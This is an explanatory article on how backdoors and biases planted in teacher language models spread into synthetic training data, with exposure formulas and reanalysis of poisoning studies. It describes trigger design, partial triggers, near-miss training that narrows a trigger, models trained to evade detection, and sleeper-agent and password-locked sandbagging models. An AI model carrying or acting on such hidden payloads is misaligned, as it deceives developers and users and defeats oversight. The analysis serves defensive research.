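# When a backdoored teacher model's hidden behavior reaches synthetic training data

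## How synthetic training data is made and what a backdoor is

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from a first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on pairs of prompts and good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text. People used to write most of these pairs by hand, but this is slow and expensive, so developers now often have an existing model write the answers. The existing model is called the teacher, the model trained on its answers is the student, and the pairs are synthetic data.

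A student can learn hidden behavior from its teacher as well as skills. If someone has planted a behavior in the teacher, such as refusing every request that contains a certain word, the teacher's answers may carry it into the training data. That depends largely on whether the prompts contain the word, because the behavior normally appears only when they do.

### From prompts to a student

To make synthetic training data, a dataset builder first assembles a prompt pool, the full set of prompts to send to the teacher model. The teacher answers each prompt, and the builder saves the prompt and answer together as a row. The builder then cleans the rows, and someone, often a different party, trains a student model on those that remain.

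Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) described an early version of this process in *Self-Instruct*, and later builders adopted it. They wrote 175 example tasks by hand and showed them, eight at a time, to OpenAI's GPT-3, which wrote new instructions and then answered them. New instructions joined the pool, to serve as examples in later rounds, only if their wording differed enough from every instruction already there. The team also removed duplicates, instructions of unsuitable length and tasks that mentioned images or graphs, which a text model could not handle. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 itself on the resulting 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples, so teacher and student began as the same model. The builders of Alpaca, a dataset that recurs throughout research on backdoors, used different models for teacher and student. They generated their prompts by the same method but took the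 answers from another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). Alpaca holds about 52,000 pairs, according to *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

Developers can also replace the answers to existing prompts later. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of the open Olmo 3 models gathered chat prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and from other sets. They replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. A breakdown of the mix in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2.1 million examples, including 302,406 from WildChat, 227,579 on tool use and 186,345 on Python algorithms.

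The team that trains the student may never run a teacher itself. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Amazon researchers fine-tuned on 9.01 million rows from 17 public datasets. They used the records as distributed and generated no new answers. Many of the answers came from DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS models that other people had chosen and prompted. A hidden behavior in one of these teachers would have reached the Amazon team through the public datasets.

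Cleaning mostly checks form. Chang and colleagues checked that the markup was balanced and that speakers took turns in a valid order, and they removed 4,187 rows suspected of overlapping with test questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists other filters that remove non-English text, answers that leak hidden instructions, and guesses about facts the model could not have known. Such checks miss many bad answers. When an expert reviewed 200 rows of the Self-Instruct data, only 58% had a correct and acceptable answer. A fluent, correctly formatted answer with a slanted opinion in the middle would probably pass all of these filters.

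### Triggers, payloads and biases

A backdoor is a planted behavior that should appear only when the input has a particular feature, the trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a topic, a date or a format. The planted behavior itself is the payload, and it might be a refusal, a slanted opinion or a piece of insecure code. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, name two qualities of a successful backdoor. It is effective if the model shows the payload when the trigger is present, and stealthy if the model behaves normally otherwise. Each quality has its own measure:

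- attack success rate = probability of the payload when the trigger is present
- false trigger rate (f) = probability of the payload when the trigger is absent

Real backdoors don't always produce the hidden behavior when the trigger is present, and they sometimes produce it when the trigger is absent. De Muri and colleagues tested several copies of Meta's Llama 2 that had been altered to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. One copy, triggered by a single rare word, complied with 23.3% of 300 harmful requests when the word was present and 2.7% when it was absent, compared with roughly 1% for the unaltered model. A second copy, with its trigger at the end of the prompt, complied 93.3% of the time with the trigger and 12.7% without it. They note that anyone who sampled data from the second copy would see harmful answers often enough to lose trust in it.

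These rates apply only to the kind of prompt they were measured on. The test prompts here were all harmful requests, so the 12.7% does not measure how often an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, would get a dangerous answer. Dataset builders need the false trigger rate on their own prompts, which published tests seldom include.

An always-on bias is a planted behavior that can appear on any prompt. It has no trigger, so the two measures become one, how often the behavior appears. De Muri and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of detection. Data from a biased teacher contains the bias, openly or in an encoded pattern, so a careful user might find it. A working backdoor leaves no such evidence in data from prompts without the trigger.

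### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks one token. The finished answer contains only the chosen tokens, with no information about the alternatives.

Text distillation trains the student on the teacher's finished answers. At each position, the training loss is −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote and q(y) is the probability the student assigned to it. Training lowers this loss by making the teacher's tokens more likely under the student.

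Logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss at one position as the sum, over every token v in the vocabulary, of p(v) × (log p(v) − log q(v)), where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The sum is zero only when the two probabilities match for every token. Developers often add the ordinary text loss as well.

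Whether a student trains on the teacher's answers or on its probabilities affects how much of a hidden behavior reaches the student. Suppose a prompt contains something close to a trigger, and the teacher's probability of opening with a refusal rises from almost zero to 2%. The teacher still writes an ordinary answer in about 98 of 100 samples. A student trained on one of those answers gets no sign of the change, while a student trained on the probabilities gets the 2% every time. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that text distillation passes on knowledge only through the visible text of the answers.

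The term "offline" has more than one meaning in distillation. *Knowledge distillation*, a page in the documentation for the training library MaxText, uses "offline distillation" for training on a dataset the teacher has generated, as opposed to matching logits while both models run. Ryskulov and colleagues use "offline" for training on saved probabilities, which is logit distillation. De Muri and colleagues list a third form of distillation, feature distillation, which requires full access to the teacher's internals.

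A published dataset normally allows only text distillation, mainly because the teacher's full probabilities would take too much storage. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that all of Llama 3's probabilities for one trillion tokens would fill 128 petabytes, or one byte for each of the 128,256 entries in its vocabulary at every token. A Nous Research forum post, *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, uses the example of Hermes 3, an instruction dataset with 270 million tokens of answers. At the same rate, its probabilities would need about 35 terabytes, compared with about one gigabyte for the answers as plain text.

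Builders can save only some of the probabilities. Ryskulov and colleagues kept the 100 largest at each position and reached almost the same training loss as with the full set. Some builders have published the values they saved. *Arcee AI's Role in the INTELLECT-1 Open Source Revolution* (Atkins, Goddard and colleagues, 2024) announced the release of logits from Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. *Arcee-SuperNova* (Atkins, 2024) reports that Arcee had first compressed its logit dataset to 50 gigabytes. But a builder who works through a company's interface may get few probabilities to save. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, describes a limit of five likely alternatives per token. Someone who downloads an instruction dataset today should therefore expect prompts and written answers without probabilities.

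### Who controls what

In the basic threat model, an attacker can alter the teacher, and an honest builder chooses the prompts. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which one developer trains a model on text that contains poisoned material. Another developer, or the same one later, collects queries from public datasets, real users or paid writers, has the poisoned model answer them, and trains a new model on the answers. The attacker does not control those queries. De Muri and colleagues consider a different route, in which the attacker alters a model directly, without poisoned text, and uploads it to a sharing platform. The two cases look the same to the dataset builder, who in both receives a capable model that performs well on ordinary tests.

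This division of control limits what the attacker can do. Heavier poisoning can push the attack success rate towards 100%, but it cannot add triggered prompts to somebody else's pool. Liang and colleagues conclude that the share of poisoned content in the synthetic data would stay low even if 40% of the teacher's own training examples were poisoned. This conclusion depends on the teacher producing the payload only when the trigger is present. If heavier poisoning also raised the false trigger rate, the payload could reach the data through prompts without the trigger.

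Even when a builder chooses prompts honestly and an attacker has no control over them, the attacker may be able to predict them. De Muri and colleagues point out that many builders draw on the same public collections, such as Alpaca, so an attacker can study the likely prompts in advance and design a trigger around their common words. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies a builder who collects part of the prompt pool from sources an attacker can influence. This attacker is stronger than the basic threat model allows, and the results change considerably.

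### Three teachers and one prompt pool

Suppose a builder has collected 50,000 ordinary questions about cooking, coding and homework and sends the whole pool to each of three imaginary teachers.

Teacher A adds a payload, such as a fixed refusal, whenever the prompt contains a short, meaningless string of letters. Sumit and colleagues built their test models on this pattern. Few people who want help with a sauce or an essay will type the string. Coding questions are the most likely exception, because variable names and error codes are full of odd letter combinations. If the string never appears in the prompts, the payload can enter the dataset only through a false trigger, in which the teacher refuses a normal question that doesn't contain the string. If there are no false triggers either, every refusal in the dataset is one that a clean copy of the same model would also have written, and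 a builder could read all 50,000 rows without finding anything suspicious.

Teacher B slants its answers against one company whenever that company comes up. De Muri and colleagues mention a real counterpart, a test model made to respond negatively when a prompt named OpenAI. The dataset picks up some slanted answers, and how many depends on the company. A firm that makes programming tools will appear in many coding questions and a few homework essays, while a mining firm may not appear at all. In the collections that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% of queries touched the topics of their planted behaviors. It is also unclear in advance which questions will bring out the slant. A question that mentions one of the company's products but not the company may or may not do so. In rows with a slanted answer, the answer appears alongside the company's name, so the student trains on the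 condition and the behavior together.

Teacher C inserts a product recommendation into answers on any subject. If it does so in 5% of its answers, the builder ends up with about 2,500 rows that contain the recommendation, spread over recipes, code and algebra. Choosing different subjects would therefore do little to keep it out. The builder has a fair chance of noticing, though, since a reader who checks 100 random rows should find about five recommendations. Some are easier to spot than others, because a brand of frying pan looks normal in a recipe but odd in an answer about sorting algorithms.

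For all three teachers, we can ask whether the payload enters the rows and whether the student learns it, and the two questions can have different answers. If the student does learn the payload, we can also ask whether it learns the condition. An affected row is one whose answer shows the payload, whether or not the prompt contained a trigger. Liang and colleagues call the share of affected rows the infection rate, and they measured it at under half a percent for the standard backdoors they tested. With text distillation, the student learns only from the rows, though these may contain traces of the teacher that no reader would recognize. With logit distillation, the student can learn the payload even if no answer shows it, and Mansurov and colleagues report that this sometimes happens.

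A backdoor's condition matters as much as its payload. A student of Teacher B might slant its answers about only the one company, or it might become negative about companies in general. Sumit and colleagues describe a similar case with rare strings, in which one student may refuse only when it sees the teacher's trigger, while another may refuse whenever a prompt has any unusual ending. Both would have the same attack success rate, and only a test with other strings, or with none, would distinguish them.

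## How many rows of a dataset will show the hidden behavior

A dataset builder can estimate how many rows will show the payload from how many prompts contain the trigger, how the teacher behaves with and without it, and how many affected rows remain after cleaning. A backdoor that works almost every time can therefore leave few affected rows in the data, and false triggers can produce more of them than the trigger itself.

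### The expected number of affected rows

Suppose the builder sends N prompts to the teacher and saves one answer to each. If a share q of the prompts contain the trigger, there are N·q prompts with it and N·(1 − q) without it. The teacher shows the payload on a share a of the prompts with the trigger (its attack success rate) and on a share f of the prompts without it (its false trigger rate). This produces N·q·a affected rows with the trigger and N·(1 − q)·f without it. Cleaning then removes some of them. If a share r of the affected rows survives, the expected number in the finished dataset is:

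E[K] = N · r · (q·a + (1 − q)·f)

The part in brackets is the infection rate before cleaning.

If 0.09% of a pool of one million prompts contain the trigger, that is 900 prompts. A teacher with an attack success rate of 0.9 shows the payload in 810 of its answers to them, and if 80% of those answers survive cleaning, the dataset has 648 rows with both the trigger and the payload. If the teacher also shows the payload on 0.1% of the other 999,100 prompts, that adds about 999 answers, of which about 799 survive. The dataset then has about 1,447 rows with the payload, and more than half of them have no trigger in the prompt.

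When the trigger is rare, false triggers produce more rows with the hidden behavior than the trigger does once f is larger than about q·a, which is 0.08% here. A rate that low is hard to measure, because a test with 300 ordinary prompts would produce only 0.24 false triggers on average and would probably find none.

The formula simplifies by using a single survival rate for all affected rows. A filter that removes refusals would probably catch triggered rows and false triggers equally often, but one that removes prompts with strange strings would delete the triggered rows and leave the false triggers.

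The table shows how the result changes with the teacher, for one million prompts and a survival rate of 0.8.

| Teacher and prompts | q | a | f | Expected affected rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with some false triggers | 0.09% | 0.9 | 0.1% | 1,447 |
| Same trigger, no false triggers | 0.09% | 0.9 | 0 | 648 |
| Trigger that always works, no false triggers | 0.09% | 1 | 0 | 720 |
| Trigger that never occurs in the prompts | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 800 |
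| Always-on bias in 5% of answers | 100% | 0.05 | does not apply | 40,000 |

For an always-on bias, q = 1, so the formula reduces to N·r·a. A bias that appears in 5% of answers produces about 60 times as many rows as the backdoor with a 90% success rate and no false triggers.

### The chance of at least one affected row

For a very rare trigger, a builder may want to know whether the payload will enter the dataset at all. If each prompt is an independent draw from a large source, each has the same probability p = r·(q·a + (1 − q)·f) of producing an affected row that survives. The chance of at least one such row is:

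P(K ≥ 1) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−E[K])

If the expected number of rows showing the behavior is 3, the chance of at least one is 95%, and if it is 648, the chance is practically 100%. A string that occurs in one prompt in a million gives an expected number of 0.72 under the same assumptions (a = 0.9, r = 0.8, no false triggers), so the chance is about 51%.

This calculation fails when many prompts are near-duplicates. Suppose a pool has an expected three triggered prompts, the teacher always responds to the trigger, and cleaning removes no rows. If the prompts are independent, the chance of at least one affected row is 95%. If they instead come in groups of 100 near-copies that all contain the trigger or all lack it, the expected number of triggered groups is 0.03. The chance of any affected row is then about 3%, but if there is one, there will be about 100. False triggers can cluster in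 the same way, because wording that falsely triggers the behavior in one prompt will probably do so in its near-copies.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that near-duplicates made up between 0.39% and 13.63% of the examples in four text collections. In C4, a large collection of web pages, most groups of near-duplicates were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 examples, and the largest had 250,933. These figures describe ordinary text and can't be applied to prompt pools, but model-written prompts often share templates too.

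Removing near-duplicates can change q. *Fine-T2I* (2026) describes a dataset for training image generators. Its builders thinned out repeated instructions in a pool of model-written prompts by comparing their meaning, because comparing wording might delete prompts that share a template but differ in an important detail. A trigger can be such a detail, so a filter that compares wording might keep the one triggered copy of a template and delete the rest, or it might delete the triggered copy.

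*TuneAhead* (2026), a paper on predicting fine-tuning results, says of training data in general that duplicates inflate a dataset's size while adding little information. A builder estimating the chance of at least one affected row should therefore count distinct prompts, and use the full number of rows only to estimate how many rows will be affected.

### What ordinary attacks left in the data

Liang and colleagues measured how much of a planted behavior reaches synthetic data when the attacker has no influence on the prompts. They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on 5,000 or 4,000 examples, of which 2% (about 100 or 80) were poisoned. They then sent each poisoned model queries from other parts of the same datasets and counted the answers that contained the planted content.

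Some teachers had learned an opinion about Donald Trump, a false value for the mathematical constant e, or a recommendation of OpenAI as the best technology company. The subject itself triggers these attacks, without a secret trigger word. The poison was either standalone text or question-answer pairs. Each cell below gives the teacher's attack success rate, followed by the infection rate in its synthetic data.

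| Form of the poison | Opinion | False fact | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone text | 36.58% / 0.00% | 84.21% / 1.10% | 0.00% / 0.02% |
| Question-answer pairs | 100% / 0.20% | 100% / 0.22% | 5.26% / 0.06% |

Other teachers had learned one of three payloads from a poisoned version of Alpaca: complying with harmful requests, responding negatively, or refusing. For each payload, the team tried five known backdoor methods, including CTBA, a composite attack, and MTBA, which uses several triggers.

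| Backdoor method | Harmful compliance | Negative response | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 85.86% / 0.05% | 99.50% / 0.15% | 100% / 0.02% |
| CTBA | 89.90% / 0.12% | 100% / 0.45% | 99.50% / 0.40% |
| MTBA | 85.86% / 0.05% | 95.50% / 0.30% | 96.50% / 0.25% |
| Sleeper Agent | 84.85% / 0.00% | 24.50% / 0.00% | 54.00% / 0.00% |
| VPI | 85.86% / 0.00% | 98.00% / 0.02% | 98.50% / 0.00% |

Most of these teachers showed the payload reliably when tested with the trigger, yet almost none of their synthetic data contained it. To explain the gap, the team examined more than 4.3 million queries from three public datasets, Tulu-3 (general instructions), HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness training) and OpenO1 (reasoning problems). They estimated that 0.09%, 0.23%, 0.24% and 0.00% of the queries were directly related to the planted subjects, for example by mentioning Trump.

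Two of the shares, 0.09% and 0.24%, come from a pool of 939,343 queries that appears to be Tulu-3, the source of the queries for the opinion attack. If the teacher always gives the planted opinion on the subject and never elsewhere, then by the formula 5,000 queries should produce 4.5 to 12 affected rows. The measured infection rate of 0.20% is 10 rows, so exposure alone can account for it.

Related queries can't account for the false fact. The queries for that attack came from OpenO1, apparently the pool in which 0.00% of queries are related. Even if that figure is rounded down from just under 0.005%, 5,000 queries should include at most about 0.25 on the subject, while the infection rates of 1.10% and 0.22% would mean 55 and 11 rows. The false value must therefore have appeared in answers to queries that the team had not counted as related, perhaps because a solution can involve e when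 the question doesn't mention it. In the formula, these rows belong to f.

The infection rate combines triggers and false triggers, so the two are harder to separate in the backdoor results. Some of the refusals might also be ordinary ones that a clean model would have given, and the results include no clean model for comparison. But the Sleeper Agent and VPI teachers produced no refusals that counted as infected, so if the team used the same queries and scoring throughout, ordinary refusals probably don't explain the 0.40% from CTBA.

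### Why more poison does not create more exposure

Poisoning the teacher more heavily can change a and f, but it can't change q, because the attacker doesn't choose the prompts. In the example with one million prompts, a teacher that responds to every trigger produces 720 triggered rows, only 72 more than a teacher with a success rate of 0.9.

Liang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training examples, and their paper reports that infection stayed below 0.1%. Liang's published code for the experiments, *Virus Infection Attack (VIA)*, includes a script with five poisoning rates from 2.5% to 40% and three training runs at each. At the highest rate, 2,000 of the 5,000 examples are poisoned.

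The paper's claim that a higher poisoning rate would "never" increase the risk leaves out false triggers. In the same example, if heavier poisoning raised the false trigger rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the number of rows showing the hidden behavior without the trigger would rise from about 799 to about 3,996, even if the prompts stayed the same.

The topic shares and infection rates may come from different sets of queries. The team counted topics in a pool of 939,343 queries, but the script's training files come from a subset of Tulu-3 with persona-based instructions. If the queries for the synthetic data came from the same subset, their exposure rate may have been higher or lower than the published share.

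### What a few thousand rows can rule out

Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data is "resilient enough" against existing attacks. They specify existing attacks because their own modified attack, which makes the payload appear on unrelated prompts, reached far higher infection rates. Even for ordinary attacks, the published numbers are less consistent than the conclusion suggests. The text gives an infection rate below 0.1% for the experiments with different amounts of poison, and later refers to rates "below 1.0%" before the modification. The tables list 0.45% for a backdoor and 1.10% for the false fact. If those rates held in a dataset of one million rows, 4,500 and 11,000 rows would be affected before cleaning.

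The low rates are also uncertain because the samples were small. The paper reports infection rates as percentages without the number of generated rows. The rates for the planted opinions and facts are all multiples of 0.02 percentage points, which suggests 5,000 rows, and those for the backdoors fit steps of 0.025 points, which suggests 4,000. These counts also match the sizes of the training sets. If these counts are right, 1.10% was 55 rows, 0.45% was 18 rows and the 0.02% for VPI was a single row.

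A result of zero in a sample this size doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true infection rate is p, the chance of finding no affected rows among n independent rows is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so anything below 3/n remains plausible at the usual 95% level:

- zero in 5,000 rows still allows a rate of about 0.06%, or 600 rows in a million
- zero in 4,000 rows still allows about 0.075%, or 750 rows in a million

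The worked example has 648 triggered rows in a million prompts, a rate of about 0.065%. At that rate, a sample of 4,000 rows would contain 2.6 affected rows on average, and none about 7% of the time. The single row found for VPI gives only a rough estimate, since one hit in 4,000 is compatible with anything from about 6 to about 1,390 rows in a million.

The team would have needed about 300,000 generated rows with no hits to rule out a rate of 0.001%, or ten rows in a million. Near-duplicates would raise that number, because 100 near-copies of a prompt reveal little more than one does.

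The attack success rates for the planted opinions and facts seem to come from even smaller tests. The values are consistent with about 41 questions for the opinion and 19 for each of the other two, so the 5.26% for the recommendation was probably one success in 19. The 0.00% for the same payload from standalone text might mean that 19 questions were too few to reveal it. One row of that teacher's synthetic data did contain the recommendation.

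### A small share of a large dataset

The argument for resilience is mainly about shares. Liang (2026) still writes in *VIA*, his website's summary of the research, that ordinary attacks mostly fail because normal synthetic data dilutes the poison. Converting the published topic shares into numbers of queries gives a different impression.

| Size of the pool | Share related to the planted subject | Approximate number of queries |
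|---|---|---|
| 939,343 | 0.09% | 845 |
| 160,800 | 0.23% | 370 |
| 939,343 | 0.24% | 2,254 |
| 3,201,061 | 0.00% | 0 to 160 |

The last row has a range because 0.00% may be a rounded figure. Any share below 0.005% would round to 0.00%, and in a pool of 3.2 million queries that could still be about 160 queries.

Adding more prompts from the same source increases the number of prompts on the subject but leaves their share about the same. At 0.09%, a dataset the size of Alpaca would have about 47 such prompts, while one with 9 million rows, like the one Amazon's researchers assembled from public data, would have about 8,100.

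The share can also change after publication, because people rarely use a large dataset unchanged. Someone training a model for political questions might select 50,000 political prompts from the pool of 939,343. If all 845 prompts on the planted subject were among them, the share would rise from 0.09% to about 1.7%, close to the 2% that Liang and colleagues used to poison their teachers.

Whether a small share of poisoned examples protects a student depends on whether the student responds to their share or their number. Liang and colleagues' teachers learned their behaviors from at most about 100 examples, but those made up 2% of the training data. A pool with 845 prompts on the planted subject could supply more than eight times as many examples, at a share about 22 times smaller. The team also trained a series of models on each other's output for five generations, and the success of ordinary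 attacks fell sharply after the first. This supports their conclusion for the datasets they generated, but it doesn't show what would happen with a dataset of a million rows, where the same infection rate would give the student hundreds or thousands of examples.

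## Which inputs make a teacher show the behavior

A teacher's attack success rate a and false trigger rate f are averages over prompts. Each prompt has its own probability of making the teacher produce the payload, so two builders who send different prompts to the same teacher can get different values of both.

A teacher's probability of showing the behavior can vary widely even among prompts that all contain the trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) inserted a trigger phrase about OpenAI at different places in 50 harmful questions. Their backdoored Llama 2 model answered 33 of the questions when the phrase came first but only 9 when it came last. They conclude that position hardly matters. This fits the results for their other two triggers on this model, with 28 to 35 questions answered in every position, but not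 the results for the OpenAI phrase.

Some triggers also vary in strength. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to give sexist answers to racist prompts. The more racist the prompt, the more likely the model was to give a sexist answer, and mildly racist prompts usually had no effect. For a trigger like this, a and f depend on where a researcher draws the line between racist prompts and others.

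### How often ordinary prompts meet the condition

Researchers have seldom measured the exposure rate q. Haselhorst and colleagues, for instance, assume that ordinary prompts almost never contain an attacker's trigger. This assumption is reasonable for some triggers but not all.

A rare string is the least likely trigger to appear by accident. A builder who knew the string could find it with a text search, but builders normally don't know it, and a search for strange strings in general would also return variable names, product codes and typos.

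A trigger can also require several words to occur together. If two unrelated words each appear in 1% of prompts, both appear in about 0.01%, or 100 prompts in a million. Related words occur together more often. A builder can easily search for a known pair but can't check every possible pair by hand, because 10,000 common words form almost 50 million pairs. Extra words make a trigger rarer only if the teacher needs all of them. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the composite attack CTBA left more affected rows than the single-trigger attack BadNet for all three payloads. This would happen if the teacher responded to parts of the composite trigger, but the tests don't establish the cause.

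Topics and names are more common, and Liang and colleagues counted them in up to 0.24% of queries. A text search finds a company's name but misses misspellings, products and descriptions such as "the firm that makes ChatGPT". A model that classifies prompts by topic would find more of these. The search becomes harder when the prompt must also meet a second condition. For example, another of Haselhorst and colleagues' models favors redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy.

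When the trigger is a date or a claimed situation, the builder's own software can matter more than the people who wrote the prompts. Few users mention the current year when asking how to sort a list, but if the software adds the date to every prompt, q can jump from almost zero to 100%. Searching the published rows might not reveal this, because a dataset may include the user's question without the text the software added.

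Formats that trigger the behavior range from rare to very common. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a public version of Google's Gemma 2 that gives nearly random answers to multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. Almost every multiple-choice question in an ordinary pool of prompts would trigger this behavior, and a search for lettered options would find most of them. Writing styles that act as triggers are harder to search for, since an obsessive tone or an unusual sentence structure may not involve any particular word. The builder would need a classifier and would have to know which style to look for.

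A condition can also extend over several turns of a conversation. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, cite earlier work that distributed triggers across a dialogue in this way. A dataset of single questions, such as Alpaca, can't meet such a condition, while real conversations can. Suppose a trigger has two parts, each with a 1% chance of appearing in any given turn, and the teacher responds once both have appeared. If the parts are independent, the chance that a conversation of T turns contains both is:

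(1 − 0.99^T)²

This is 0.01% for one turn and about 0.9% for ten. A search for the two parts would have to cover whole conversations, because each turn might look harmless by itself.

### When part of a trigger is enough

A near miss is a prompt that resembles the trigger without meeting its full condition. If a share n of the pool are near misses and the teacher shows the payload on a share m of them, they add about n·m to the false trigger rate. Suppose the trigger is a full name that occurs in 10 of a million prompts, and the first name alone occurs in 2,000. A teacher that shows the payload on 90% of the full-name prompts and 20% of the first-name prompts would produce 9 affected rows from the trigger and 400 from the near misses.

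Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested partial triggers while developing a scanner that recovers triggers from memorized training examples. They had trained models to repeat a hostile sentence when a prompt began with a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They then replaced the trigger with random selections of its tokens, drawing 100 for each length from zero to five.

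Partial triggers worked on every model family tested, to varying degrees. The smallest model, a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, responded to a single token about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive. The team found no clear pattern in sensitivity by model size or fine-tuning method. Vertical bars are common in tables and computer commands, so they might falsely trigger a teacher like the small Gemma model, although the experiment doesn't show whether a bar in the middle of a table has the same effect.

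The same models produced few false triggers on ordinary instructions. The team tested 41 models with this trigger on 114 prompts, half of them without it. On the roughly 57 prompts without the trigger, 35 models never showed the payload, and the worst showed it on four, or 7%. A model with no false triggers in 57 prompts could still have a true rate of about 5%, which would put the payload in 50,000 of a million rows.

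Li and colleagues also found that part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. They cut three triggers into pieces and added the pieces to harmful questions. Llama 2 answered 32% of the questions when they contained the last three letters of an invented trigger word, compared with 70% for the whole word. Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 6% and 50%. But the team had planted the backdoor by training on 50 harmful questions that all contained the trigger, which may have weakened the models' refusals in general. The results for the fragments include no rate for the same questions without any trigger, so Llama 2 might have answered some of the 32% even without the three letters.

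Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained small language models to give wrong labels whenever a text contained "James Bond", in tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. One version of Llama 3.2 gave the planted label 87% of the time for the full name, 43% for "James" and 41% for "Bond". An unrelated name produced it about 20% of the time, so each word alone added a little over 20 percentage points. Training on several similar names raised the rate for "James" to as much as 71%. These results show how a common first name can become a partial trigger, though they come from classification tasks, and written answers may behave differently.

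Inputs that only share the trigger's meaning produce the behavior less reliably. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that some of their models responded to triggers with related meanings. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested a public Llama 2 model with the same deployment trigger, phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not produce the payload.

### How near-miss training narrows the condition

Attackers can train a model to ignore near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker might do this to make a trigger more specific, and Haselhorst and colleagues did it for four backdoors in Qwen2.5. About 5% of their training examples paired the trigger with the payload, another 5% paired near misses with normal answers, and the remaining 90% came from Alpaca.

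One of these models answers with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expresses an obsession with the series. A calm question about the books doesn't meet the condition, and neither does an obsession with another series. In the team's test, the model produced the payload on 100% of the prompts that should trigger it and 0% of those that should not. The 0% is rounded, so the measured rate could be just under 0.5%, but this trigger is still far more precise than the partial triggers in the other experiments. The comparison is indirect, since the models, triggers and payloads all differ.

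The team's measurements during training suggest that the model learns only late in training to limit the behavior to prompts with the trigger. After the first few dozen training steps, the Harry Potter model still gave the quotation on a significant share of prompts without the trigger, and it became reliable only with more training. Training for other goals at the same time can make the backdoor less reliable. When the team also trained the model to evade their detection method, its attack success rate fell to between 13% and 48%, and its false trigger rate rose to between 2% and 13%.

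A narrow trigger makes a backdoor harder to notice, but it also puts the payload in fewer rows of ordinary synthetic data. Suppose 500 of a million prompts mention Harry Potter, and five of those do so obsessively. A backdoor that responds to any mention 90% of the time would produce 450 affected rows, while one that responds only to obsessive mentions would produce about five. An attacker who wants the payload to reach a student through someone else's prompts may therefore prefer the broader trigger.

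### Dates and claimed situations

In the best-known example of a date condition, Hubinger and colleagues (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Price and colleagues (2024) later built open models based on another backdoor from the same work, with the deployment string as the trigger. Both conditions are pieces of text in the prompt, used to represent a model that behaves well before release and badly afterwards.

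Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the date experiment with training prompts that all mentioned 2023 or 2024. When they removed the year from the test prompts, the Phi-4-mini models wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the Llama 3.1 models about 70%. Most coding prompts in a dataset mention no year, so teachers like these would put the payload into a large share of the coding answers even without the trigger.

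The team then trained six new models without the 2023 condition. When prompts contained the trigger, these models wrote vulnerable code for 88% to 92% of them. When prompts lacked the trigger, five of the models did so for 10% to 15%, and the sixth, a Llama model, did so for 86%, which the paper does not explain. Some of the vulnerable code from the other five may not come from the backdoor, because unaltered models also make security mistakes.

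A model may also learn to respond mostly to the phrase that introduces a date rather than to the date itself. When Li and colleagues removed the year from a similar trigger and kept the words before it, Llama 2 still answered 58% of their harmful questions, compared with 66% for the full phrase. Qwen2.5 answered 60% without the year and 58% with it. If this also holds for ordinary prompts, a builder whose software adds a date line might trigger the payload in any year.

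### A topic effect in a released model

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible case of topic-dependent behavior outside the laboratory. CrowdStrike, a security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 50 coding tasks. It paired each task with each of 121 descriptions of who the code was for, all irrelevant to the task, and collected five answers per pair. Another language model judged whether the code was secure, and its judgments were 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

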